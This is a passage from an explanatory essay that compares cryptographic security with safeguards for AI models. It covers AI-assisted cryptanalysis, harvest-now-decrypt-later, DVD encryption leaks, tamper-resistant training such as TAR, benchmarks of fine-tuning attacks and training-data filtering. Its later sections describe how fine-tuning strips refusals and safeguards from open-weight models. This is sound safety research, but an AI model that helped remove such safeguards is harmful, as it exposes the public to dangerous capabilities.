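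HQC may differ from ML-KEM less than "different mathematics" suggests. Decoding a random code amounts to solving noisy equations with remainders after division by 2, so it closely resembles LWE. HQC also saves space much as ML-KEM does, by making each row a rotation of the one before. Anthropic's algorithm works on lattices and does not automatically carry over to codes. Still, someone worried about structure in general would get more protection from adding FrodoKEM or a less structured code-based scheme, though the keys would be larger.

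The case for combining schemes also depends on their failures being unrelated. If each of two schemes had a 5% chance of failing in the next decade and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. That figure now looks optimistic, because the same few laboratories, using similar models, found both the weakness in structured lattices and the undisclosed weaknesses in current cryptography within a short time. A model that makes progress on one kind of mathematics may well make progress on another. The popular pairing of ML-KEM with Curve25519 is still better than either alone, but both are now under some suspicion.

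### Open cryptanalysis with AI systems

Structured lattices had a good record against public attack. Researchers had studied the ring version of LWE since 2010, but the number of years is a poor measure of how much effort went into breaking it. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, pointed out that decades of attacks with ordinary computers had failed, while far fewer people had looked for quantum attacks.

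He was writing about Chen (2024), whose *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE itself, including unstructured ones. Other researchers found an error in it after eight days, and Chen withdrew the claim. Public scrutiny worked very well, but it relied on a few specialists putting aside their other work to read a difficult paper.

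AI systems change how attacks are found and how results are checked. Two researchers had already shown that a certain hidden symmetry would make HAWK much easier to break, but they did not have one that applied to it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry. Partial attacks in old papers are now more dangerous, because a model can try to complete thousands of them. Checking can also get easier. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that researchers spent weeks validating that project's results. By comparison, a 12-core computer can check the Lean proofs for all four lattice papers in little more than an hour.

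HAWK's designers withdrew it, and Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, takes this as evidence that the evaluation process worked. That conclusion is fair for HAWK, which nobody had deployed. It is less reassuring for ML-KEM, which passed the same type of evaluation before models like Claude Mythos existed and was protecting most of Cloudflare's human traffic by the time one examined it.

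Some of the machine-assisted work supports the older hardness assumptions. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to break eight published constructions, and every failure lay in what the designers had built on top of an assumption, not in the assumption itself. This research is also happening outside the large laboratories. The main result of *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) came from a conversation with ChatGPT in July. The problem is closely related to unstructured LWE, but the algorithm needs far more quantum states than the known conversion from LWE can supply, so it isn't an attack on standard LWE.

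Surviving public attack is therefore still good evidence of security, but a record from before 2026 counts for less than it did. A year of serious attempts by current models may be worth more than the previous ten years of attempts. CIRG already treats Anthropic's failure to break unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that they are secure. Outsiders can use such failures as evidence only if laboratories report them, and CIRG has asked laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. When a laboratory publishes nothing about a scheme, outsiders can't tell whether its models attacked the scheme and failed, never tried, or found something the laboratory hasn't disclosed.

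## Recorded messages and encrypted DVDs: where cryptography cannot migrate

A new algorithm protects only what people encrypt with it. If somebody else already has a copy of data encrypted with the old algorithm, the owner can't re-encrypt that copy. Cryptography therefore also has objects that nobody can repair after release, such as messages that a spy has recorded and films that studios have sold on encrypted discs. The spy doesn't have the key, but the disc buyer has one inside the player.

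### Harvest now, decrypt later

A spy who taps a cable can record a TLS connection without breaking its encryption. Both halves of the key exchange cross the network in the open, followed by the encrypted pages. If someone later finds a way to break the key exchange, the spy can compute the shared key from the two recorded halves and read the pages. This is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later". In *FAQs Financial Sector Risks Quantum Computing*, the U.S. Treasury tells financial firms that any data without quantum-resistant protection today may become readable this way. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA said in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

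Victims can't tell whether their traffic has been harvested. Ivezic (2026) points out in *You Cannot Detect Harvest Now, Decrypt Later (HNDL). Period* that copying passing traffic leaves no trace. For the same reason, outsiders have no good measure of how much traffic anyone has stored. Companies have begun to sell products that supposedly detect harvesting, but these products can detect only ordinary theft of files from inside a network.

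Modern browsers and servers generate fresh secrets for each connection, so even if the spy could break a key exchange, each one in the archive would have to be attacked separately. If each attack took a quantum computer a day, it could decrypt 365 connections a year, and the spy would need to choose them well. Older recordings may be easier to decrypt. If a server used static RSA key exchange, breaking its one long-term key would let the spy decrypt every recorded connection that relied on it.

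### Mosca's inequality

Whether a secret survives depends on three lengths of time. Let x be the number of years the information has to stay secret, y the number of years until its owner finishes migrating, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old algorithm. The owner is safe only if

x + y ≤ z.

The rule is named after the Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca, who argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) that systems meant to keep long-term secrets should migrate even sooner than others.

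The rule follows from counting years from today. A message sent in year t has to stay secret until year t + x, so it is safe if t + x ≤ z. The owner keeps using the old algorithm until year y, so the last message sent under it has to stay secret until year y + x. No earlier message has to stay secret past that year, so all the messages are safe if y + x ≤ z.

Mascelli and Rodden (2025), in *Harvest Now Decrypt Later*, a Federal Reserve working paper, give an example with data that must stay secret for ten years. An attacker harvests it in 2025, the owner finishes migrating in 2027, and a quantum computer breaks the old algorithm in 2030. Here x is 10, y is 2 and z is 5, so the left side comes to 12 and the owner misses by seven years. The same assumptions give different results for messages sent in different years:

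| Message sent | Must stay secret until | Years readable while still sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2029 | none |
| 2022 | 2032 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2035 | 5 |
| 2027, the last under the old algorithm | 2037 | 7 |

The migration time y matters in the inequality only for messages that haven't been sent yet. For a message the spy already has, t is fixed, and the condition t + x ≤ z doesn't contain y. If the owner in this example had migrated overnight in 2025, the messages of 2026 and 2027 would have been safe from this attack, but those sent between 2020 and 2025 would still become readable too early.

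The US federal timetable looks demanding by the same calculation. At the end of 2026, an agency that plans to finish at the 2035 deadline has a y of 9. If its data must stay secret for ten years, z has to be at least 19, so the old algorithms must remain unbroken until the end of 2045. For the most important systems, which have to change their key exchange by the end of 2030, the corresponding year is 2040. Some equipment will do worse. The NSA has warned that some of what people buy today may be impossible to secure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). If the owner keeps using such a device, y is the rest of its working life.

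Nobody knows z, the time until the first attacker succeeds, and that attacker has good reason to keep the break secret. The break could also come without a quantum computer, and the undisclosed findings of Anthropic and OpenAI may have made z much shorter for some elliptic curves.

Mascelli and Rodden focus mainly on Bitcoin, where people can harvest data without spying because anyone who runs a full node, a computer that checks the network's transactions, downloads the entire ledger. Owners could protect their coins by moving them to addresses with post-quantum signatures. But this would not protect the privacy of earlier transactions, because other people already hold copies of them, and Mascelli and Rodden found no adequate remedy. They acknowledge that much of Bitcoin's ledger is already public, so there may be little left to expose. The problem is probably more serious for ledgers that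 use public-key cryptography to hide the amounts and the parties.

### Choosing a margin in advance

An owner can sometimes shorten x afterwards by making the information worthless. A company can change a password that appeared in a recorded message, and a bank can cancel a card, but a patient can't change a medical history.

Otherwise the only protection is the security margin the sender chose when encrypting. Large symmetric keys give a very wide margin. A quantum computer could search for such a key with Grover's algorithm, which finds an n-bit key in about 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n. For AES-128 that is about 2^64 steps, but they have to run one after another, and Entrust's *a bridge to post quantum cryptography* (2021) quotes NIST's conclusion that the algorithm will quite likely give little or no advantage against AES.

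Extra machines help very little, because an attacker who divides the keys among M quantum computers finishes only √M times faster. A machine that performed a million steps a second would need about 580,000 years to find an AES-128 key, and finishing in one year would take some 340 billion such machines. With AES-256, even a perfect Grover search needs 2^128 steps. AES-256 uses fourteen rounds of scrambling instead of ten, so the sender does about 40% more computation.

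A long symmetric key does not protect a TLS session if an eavesdropper can break the public-key exchange that produced it. The extra length does help if the two ends shared a key in advance, as WireGuard allows, or if they used a hybrid key exchange and at least one of its two component algorithms remains unbroken.

### The Content Scramble System

Film studios had a harder problem because they wanted customers to be able to watch a film but not copy it. Digital copies, unlike videotape copies, don't get worse with each generation, so the studios worried about piracy as the DVD neared the market. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba had developed. The United States District Court's ruling in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000) describes this history.

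A customer took home an encrypted film on disc and played it on a machine containing a decryption key. Each licensed manufacturer had its own key. Every disc carried about 400 key entries so that any licensed player could open it, as the 1999 news story *Why the DVD Hack Was a Cinch* explains. The licence required manufacturers to hide their keys and forbade them to build players with a digital output that people could use for copying.

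Xing Technologies, which made a software player, left its key unencrypted. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online reverse-engineered a licensed player and found the algorithm and keys. They wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs and saved the films as ordinary files. Johansen later testified that he had wanted to watch DVDs on a Linux computer, though the program ran on Windows.

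The studios could perhaps have left Xing's key off new discs, but within weeks this would have been pointless, because the cipher turned out to be weak too. CSS keys had 40 bits, so trying them all would take 2^40 attempts, about a trillion. In *More on CSS*, Stevenson (1999) described an attack that recovered a key with a workload of 2^16, about 65,000. In *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (1999), he concluded that people could have copied the discs even if every manufacturer had hidden its key perfectly. He told the United States District Court (2000) that it hadn't taken him long to find serious weaknesses. The designers had kept the cipher secret, so outsiders couldn't examine it until more than two years after the first discs went on sale.

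Legal action also failed to contain the program. The studios sent letters to websites that offered DeCSS, and some took it down. In January 2000 the studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine, *2600*, and won a preliminary order against him. He removed the program from his site but kept a list of links to other copies, and by July the list had grown to nearly five hundred links.

Judge Lewis Kaplan, who ruled for the studios in August, compared copyright infringement to two kinds of epidemic. When people fall ill from a poisoned well, the authorities can close the well, much as a publisher could once find a pirate's printing press and shut it down. A program like DeCSS spreads from person to person, so stopping its first distributor doesn't stop the spread. Kaplan thought the comparison failed in one respect, because sick people usually look for treatment, while people who have DeCSS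 don't suffer from it and won't come forward to give it up.

Replacing CSS would have been very difficult too. By then more than five million American households owned DVD players, and the studios had released over 4,000 films on DVD. A disc with a new cipher wouldn't have worked in the old players, and the discs already sold would have kept the old cipher.

### Revoking players on new discs

When the industry designed the next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, it assumed that keys would leak. According to slides from a conference of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypted the video with AES rather than another weak cipher. It also let a central licensing authority shut out any player whose keys had leaked. In *More AACS Cracking*, Schneier (2007) noted that both formats could recover security for future films, but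 thought it remained to be seen how well this would work.

Each player had a set of secret device keys, from which it computed a processing key. The processing key unlocked the disc's title key, which decrypted the film. To revoke a player, the authority changed a block of data on new discs so that this player would compute a wrong key while all the others still computed the right one. BetaNews' *HD DVD User Claims to Have Bypassed AACS Encryption* quotes the AACS documentation on this process. Because each player could have its own set of device keys, the authority could shut out a single machine, whereas under CSS, dropping a manufacturer's key would have cut off all of its customers.

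None of this affected discs that people had already bought. A revoked player could still open them, and so could anyone who had copied its keys.

The first attackers found title keys, each of which opened only one film. In February 2007 someone using the name Arnezami extracted a processing key from a software player. This key apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market, because of a quirk in how the authority had chosen its processing keys. The authority decided to revoke the leaked keys, but its licence required it to give manufacturers ninety days' notice so they could update their players.

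*AACS Updated, Broken Again*, a post on Freedom to Tinker, a blog by Princeton computer scientists, describes what happened after the leaked keys were revoked. The first discs those keys could not unlock were due in shops in late May, about three months after the leak. Days before they went on sale, SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, released an update that could copy them. The company had apparently extracted a key from a different player and held it back until the authority had revoked the others. The authority could revoke this key too, but only after another ninety days, and every disc on sale until then would remain copyable.

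Sometimes the authority is better off not revoking a key. Suppose an attacker has one player's device keys and uses them to publish title keys for a few films a week. If the authority revokes the player, the attacker has no reason to keep the device keys secret. He can publish them, which lets anyone decrypt every disc sold so far. If the authority does nothing, most of the old films stay protected. An attacker who understands this can publish title keys just slowly enough that revoking the player isn't worthwhile.

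The authority also had to know which player to revoke. The designers had prepared for attackers who kept their device keys secret but ran a website that unlocked discs on request. The authority could send the site a fake disc header that only about half of all players could open, use the reply to tell which half contained the compromised player, and repeat the test on that half. Twenty such tests would find one player among a million, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, though a site with keys from several players could make this harder. A published processing key, however, revealed little about which device the attacker had cracked, as Hal Finney pointed out in a message that Metzger (2007) quotes in *AACS and Processing Key*. In this case, the attackers had hardly tried to hide which device they had cracked.

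In the spring of 2007 the authority also sent legal demands to websites that had published Arnezami's sixteen-byte key. Freedom to Tinker's *Why the 09ers Are So Upset* recounts that the news site Digg began deleting posts that contained the key. Users then posted it faster than the administrators could remove it, and Digg gave up within a day or so. The blog argued that if the authority could suppress sixteen bytes, it should have found it easier to suppress the pirated films, which were more than a gigabyte each.

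### Withheld keys and supplied keys

AACS failed even though it used AES, the same cipher that protects a well-encrypted message. An eavesdropper doesn't have the key to a message and has to search for it, and the sender can make that search as long as necessary by adding bits. The owner of a disc player already has the key inside the player and only has to find where the manufacturer put it. A longer key wouldn't help, because it is about as easy to copy out of a player as a short one.

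Hiding a key provides some protection. Xing's key and Arnezami's both came out of software players, and a key inside a chip is usually harder to extract. Even temporary protection can be valuable because studios release a film in stages, from cinemas to broadcast television, and a few months without copies could be worth a lot of money. But nobody can express the difficulty of extracting a hidden key as a power of two, and one successful attacker can share the results with everyone else.

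A downloaded AI model resembles an encrypted DVD in most ways, because it has to run on its holder's machine, where the weights must be in usable form to compute an answer. The developer could encrypt the file, but would then have to supply the key with it, as the studios did. A sealed chip could protect that key better, but then the holder couldn't freely modify the model, and it would no longer be an open-weight model in the usual sense.

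The comparison fits trained refusals especially well. A licensed DVD player decrypted the whole film but had no output for copying it. A model trained to refuse a request still has the ability to fulfill it, and a little fine-tuning can remove the refusal. Kaplan's point about contagion applies to the altered weights too.

The developer is worse off than the studios were in one respect. AACS revocation was somewhat effective because people wanted new films, and the authority controlled what went onto those discs. A downloaded model keeps working without anything further from its developer, so the developer has nothing comparable to withhold.

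The comparison between a model and a recorded message is stronger when the developer has left a subject out of the training data. Someone who holds the weights may then have to get that knowledge from somewhere else, as an eavesdropper has to get the key. The model might even be safer than the message, because a ciphertext contains the whole message in scrambled form, while the weights may contain very little about the missing subject. However, the missing knowledge can be easier to get than a secret key, since a subject like chemistry is covered in published textbooks.

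The holder of a model can store it until fine-tuning becomes cheaper or better, just as someone with recorded traffic or an encrypted DVD can wait for a better attack. Mosca's inequality is therefore relevant again, but the ability to wait doesn't make either recorded traffic or DVDs the better comparison.

Even where knowledge really is missing from a model, the developer doesn't get the security margin that a cipher provides. An eavesdropper who guesses an AES key with a single wrong bit gets gibberish, with no hint that the guess was close. Someone retraining a model can test it as they go to see whether it is improving, and training works by following small improvements. The missing ability can therefore come back gradually, and the developer has no equivalent of adding a key bit to double the attacker's work.

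## Tamper-resistant training: a safeguard without a hardness assumption

The sender of a message can choose a large security margin before encrypting it. Some researchers have tried to build a similar margin into the safeguards in a model's weights, so that removing them costs more than most attackers can spend. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced the best-known attempt, a training method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). In the paper's tests, the safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps, but other researchers later removed them much faster.

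### The attacker TAR was meant to stop

In the notation of Tamirisa and colleagues, a developer starts with weights θ, adds a safeguard G and releases the result, θ_G. An attacker can then change any of the weights to produce θ_G′. Each version of the model has a safety score, which is high if the model lacks dangerous knowledge or refuses dangerous requests, and a capability score, which measures how well it does everything else. The developer wants both scores to be high at release, and the safety score to stay high in θ_G′. Without the capability score the problem would be trivial, because the developer could overwrite the weights with random noise, leaving the attacker nothing useful to recover.

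The attacker has a limited computing budget, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights after processing a small batch of examples. Tamirisa and colleagues assume nobody will use a significant fraction of the computing that the original training took, because with that much an attacker could train a model without safeguards. They also leave out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a refusal without changing the weights.

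They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the safety score of θ_G′ remains high across "a broad range of strong test-time adversarial attacks".

### Training against simulated attacks

TAR prepares a model for attacks by carrying out many of them during training.

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which can be fragile.
2. The training program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps.
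3. It measures how far the attack succeeded, then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would succeed less well. Calculating the exact adjustment through all 64 steps would be very expensive, so the program uses an approximation.
4. In the same adjustment, it tries to preserve the model's performance on harmless text.

For the experiments on dangerous knowledge, the researchers repeated this cycle 750 times with a variety of attacks. In symbols, they looked for weights θ that minimise

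λ₁ × (average of L₁(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L₂(θ),

where L₁ is large when attacks succeed, L₂ is large when the model does badly on harmless text, and the two λs set the balance between these aims. The technique comes from meta-learning, which normally looks for weights that can learn a new task quickly. TAR looks for weights that learn certain tasks badly.

The choice of L₁ mattered a great deal. When the researchers tried to maximize the attacker's errors, the errors grew enormous in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered. An objective that kept the attacked model's predictions uncertain throughout the attack worked better.

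TAR was tested on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. The table gives the average accuracy after up to 26 different attacks, and includes RMU, an earlier method of suppressing knowledge.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR at release | TAR after attacks | RMU after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
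| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

This protection lowered the model's accuracy on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks still worked on the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Some attacks unlike those in the simulations also succeeded, though Tamirisa and colleagues thought future work could easily fix this.

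### What later tests found

Those averages cover only the attacks that TAR's designers thought to try. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that such safeguards are extremely hard to test and can easily look more durable than they are. They advised researchers to claim durability only against precisely defined attackers.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) retested TAR and other defences on biosecurity questions, using five values of an ordinary training setting. All of the defences failed. At four of the five values, the TAR model passed 60% accuracy after an average of 66 to 126 steps, while an unprotected model needed 10 to 30. TAR made recovery three to seven times longer, though part of the difference may come from the TAR model's lower starting score. At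 the fifth value, the TAR model still scored only 31% after 510 steps, so a tester who had tried only that value would have thought the safeguard was strong.

To make results comparable, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH*, a public collection of attacks, defences and tests. The project, led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit research group FAR.AI, began with 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened, including one with TAR.

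The team tested every model against nine kinds of tampering, from deliberately harmful training to fine-tuning on harmless data. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search might have favoured models that agreed to every request but were too damaged to give useful answers.

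The team scored each answer to a dangerous request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score for its Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76, but the hardened model scored only 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with 45% for the original. Some of that loss came from ignoring the requested answer format, but most came from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly with one and not at all with the other two.

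These scores don't show that any of the models could help someone cause serious harm. None of the 21 models had more than 8 billion parameters, but smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, with scores as high as 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be safer. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain concludes that existing defences can't guarantee the safety of a public model once anyone can modify it.

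The defences were more useful against weak attacks. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for an attack that used few training steps and little harmful data, it reduced one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might stop an honest user from removing a safeguard by accident. Rosati and colleagues distinguish this from security against someone who is trying to remove the safeguard.

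### TAR's definition beside a cipher's

Cryptographers usually define security as a game. In a standard one for encryption, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them picked at random, and has to say which it was. If the attacker is right with probability p, the advantage is

2 × |p − 1/2|,

which is 0 for a pure guess and 1 for certainty. The cipher is secure if every attacker within a stated budget has an advantage below some tiny number ε.

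| Part of the definition | Encryption | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded attacker | any method within the budget | a set of fine-tuning attacks, 500 steps by default |
| Public method | yes | yes |
| Secret key | yes, and users can replace it | none |
| Security parameter | key length, or the size of a lattice | none |
| Reduction to a studied problem | many public-key schemes, but not AES | none |

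Both definitions limit the attacker's budget, but the encryption game covers every method within that budget, including methods nobody has invented yet. TAR's definition covers a range of attacks and doesn't specify how broad that range must be or how high the safety score must stay.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. For an attack A, let τ(A) be the number of training steps it needs to bring the model's error on the dangerous task down to a chosen level. A certificate is a number B, calculated from the released model, for which

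B ≤ τ(A) for every attack A in a stated family.

This would be the closest equivalent of a security level, but nobody has a useful way of calculating B for a large language model. Measuring how much information about a subject remains in the weights isn't enough, and this limitation also matters for developers who filter their training data. In one experiment, rewriting a small model's weights without changing any of its answers cut the number of steps needed to restore a removed ability from 280 to 25. A certificate that covers attackers who can rewrite the weights this way can't guarantee more than 25 steps for that model, however many steps other attacks take.

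A more basic difference is that tamper-resistant training has no key. A cipher's key separates authorized users from everyone else. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical records has the same weights and software as an attacker, so the safeguard can distinguish between them only by their training data.

A security parameter lets a designer choose how much harder an attack should be than normal use. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* that methods for protecting released weights often set this parameter implicitly, through something like the model's size. A developer can run TAR for longer or with more simulated attacks, but has no formula for how many more steps an attacker will then need.

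A reduction for TAR would have to prove that any way of restoring the dangerous ability with little computation also gives a fast solution to a well-studied mathematical problem. Nobody has such a proof for TAR or for AES, so the missing proof alone can't explain why people trust AES and not TAR. But AES comes with an exact claim about how much computation an attack requires, and cryptanalysts have failed to refute that claim for more than two decades. Tamirisa and colleagues made a looser claim about TAR, and it held up poorly once others tested it thoroughly.

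TaylorMLP, a method meant to let people run a model without learning its original weights, also had no key and no proof. Yang and colleagues recovered more than 99.7% of the protected weights in every model they tried, for at most 22 cents of computing. They add that a developer who has already released a model this way can't easily switch to another scheme.

### Locking weights

The nearest approach to a keyed definition comes from researchers at Apple. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define a lock as a method that uses private information s to turn an ordinary model f into a locked model g. The attacker has g and knows the method, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, but doesn't have s. The locked model must perform almost as well as the original. The lock has a factor κ, greater than 1, if for every new task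 and every level of performance p,

cost of training g to reach p ≥ κ × cost of training f to reach p.

They measure an attack by the GPU-hours it takes, including the attacker's failed experiments, and use the strategy that takes the fewest GPU-hours among those an attacker could actually carry out. This definition is much closer to a cryptographic one than TAR's is. It also assumes that the attacker has far less compute than it would take to train a comparable model, or to distill one by training a new model to imitate the locked model's answers.

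Sakamoto and colleagues' lock exploits the extra memory that training a network normally requires. A computer running a network can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, but during training it normally keeps those outputs until it has calculated how to adjust the weights. They replace parts of the model with long chains of thin layers that compute nearly the same function, so training needs much more memory and also becomes less stable.

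They avoided TAR's approach of searching for weights that resist training. They argue that a developer has to find such weights by training, and that the attacker can use the same tools to train away from them.

On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the locked version needed at least 6.4 times as much computation as the original to reach the same result. It took 109 times as many GPU-hours, but better software could remove some of that slowdown. For a cipher, a factor of 6.4 would be equivalent to less than three bits of security, and a factor of 109 to about seven.

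The definition allows a secret, but the method has no key in the ordinary sense. The closest thing to one is the original model, which the developer keeps and could give to a trusted hospital that wanted to fine-tune it with less compute. But if the hospital leaked it, anyone could use it to bypass the lock, and the developer couldn't issue a new key for the copies already released. Without the original, the hospital needs the extra compute too, because the lock makes fine-tuning harder for any purpose.

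Chain length works somewhat like a security parameter. Against the simplest attack, κ grows roughly in proportion to chain length, but longer chains slow the model down. With the longest chains, a model with 8 billion parameters took up to 2.35 times as long to process a prompt.

An attacker can also convert the locked model back into an ordinary one. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this takes about as many resources as locking the model did, so it makes little sense for a single task. But the attacker has to do it only once and can then share the converted model.

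Rosati, Zeng and colleagues proved a more general limit. They built a defence, SpecDef, that made ordinary fine-tuning fail at every setting they tried once they had made it strong enough. They then showed that a knowledgeable attacker can undo SpecDef, along with a broad class of other methods that work by slowing training down, but that the resulting model is larger. For a small model, undoing the defence took about four times as many parameters. When they made the defence a hundred times stronger, it took about ten times as many, and training still needed only 9.3 gigabytes of graphics memory. The resources the attacker needed therefore grew much more slowly than the strength of the defence, unlike in encryption, where a little extra work by the defender multiplies the attacker's work.

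### The retraining ceiling

Even a perfect safeguard of this type has a ceiling. The circumvention cost is the least an attacker must spend to recover the ability that the safeguard was meant to withhold. Since an attacker can always ignore the released model and train another,

circumvention cost ≤ cost of training an equivalent model without the safeguard.

Tamirisa and colleagues exclude such attackers from their threat model. Sakamoto and colleagues state that no defence can withstand these attackers, and add that distillation takes about as many resources as training from scratch.

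If a model took 10^26 operations to train, for example, the ceiling would be about 2^86 operations. An arithmetic operation isn't the same as testing a key, but this is loosely a security level of 86 bits, well below the 128 of AES-128. The sender of a message can choose a longer key with little extra computation, but a developer can raise the ceiling only by training a model with more computation, and that model will probably also have more dangerous abilities. The ceiling drops as training requires less computation, or when somebody else releases a comparable model without the safeguard.

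The ceiling isn't yet the main problem, because present safeguards are so far below it. If training a model cost $100 million, a safeguard that reached even 1% of the ceiling would cost an attacker $1 million to remove. That would stop most people, though not a government, and it would help only until someone who had paid to remove the safeguard shared the modified model.

### Could public testing produce a hardness assumption?

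Cryptography's hardness assumptions weren't well tested at first either. Researchers publicly attacked learning with errors, for example, for years before anyone had good reason to rely on it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, describes methods like TAR as promising but still at an early stage. TamperBench gives researchers a common set of attacks, which should make weak defences easier to spot.

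Theorists have also shown that some learning tasks are as hard as problems that cryptographers use. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) studies the task of reproducing a small network from its answers to random inputs. The proof, which has a security parameter n, shows that a fast general method for this task would give a surprisingly fast solution to learning with rounding. That problem resembles learning with errors, except that the right-hand sides of the equations are rounded instead of changed at random. *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer* (2024) has a similar result for attention layers, a main component of language models. Its proof needs the slightly stronger assumption that the problem stays hard even if some information about the secret leaks.

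Reductions are possible in machine learning, but these don't protect a released model. They apply to a learner who sees only a network's inputs and outputs, while the attacker here has all the weights. They also show only that some networks are hard to learn, and a safeguard added to a trained model is usually meant to suppress something the model has already learned by ordinary training. A hardness proof would have to show why learning it again is much harder than learning it the first time.

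Public testing is also less efficient for models than for ciphers. Every AES user benefits when an attack on AES fails, because they all use the same algorithm. TAR's different results on three models suggest that a safeguard needs new tests for each model, and perhaps for each way of training it.

A hardness assumption might instead come from cryptography. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest investigating functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder compute one particular function of encrypted data and learn nothing else. Yang and colleagues note that cryptographic protocols can already run a model while hiding its weights, with security proofs based on standard assumptions, but they are orders of magnitude too slow for large models. Even if they became fast enough, a model with hidden weights would no longer be open-weight.

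Testing safeguards on released models carries a risk that cryptographers mostly avoid. They broke SIKE and HAWK before anyone depended on them. If a developer releases a capable model with an experimental safeguard and testers break the safeguard a year later, they will have learned something useful for the next model, but the released one will stay unprotected.

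## Filtered training data: removing knowledge before release

TAR and similar methods are meant to block access to knowledge that a model already has. A developer can instead remove documents on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. Anyone who downloads the weights can still remove the model's refusals, but its answers on that subject should be poor. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that studied the method, gives the example of a model that never refuses a question about bombs but doesn't know how to make one.

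Filtering a subject out of the training data might protect a model even after release, without needing a patch. An attacker would have to teach the model the missing subject, so the strength of the protection depends on how quickly the model can learn it.

### How the filter worked

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wrote *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind the blog post. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied only the choice of documents. They wanted to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. To avoid handling truly dangerous material, they used the background knowledge covered by a public multiple-choice quiz as a stand-in.

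The full filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of about 6,000 terms that rarely appear outside the subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further checks. A small language model trained on expert-labelled papers then identifies which of the rest to remove. Filtering more than 400 million documents this way added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

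For the first 500 billion tokens, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list caught, about 8% of the total. The "strong" filter treated the last 50 billion tokens the same way and removed about 9% of the documents. The "weak" filter used both stages on those tokens and removed about 5%.

The effect of filtering was hard to measure because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the quiz, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance.

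The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of other subjects, common sense, and reading, although EleutherAI reports a slight drop in general knowledge with the strong filter. Standard tests could miss some damage, because a word list also removes a lot of harmless biology text.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. When other groups removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data.

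### Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

To test tamper resistance, the researchers fine-tuned the models on two passes through about 24,000 scientific papers on the filtered subject, using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which aims to scramble a trained model's internal processing of a subject. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate, and had performed poorly in earlier tests. Circuit breaking failed after far less fine-tuning, and the researchers put filtering's advantage at more than a factor of ten.

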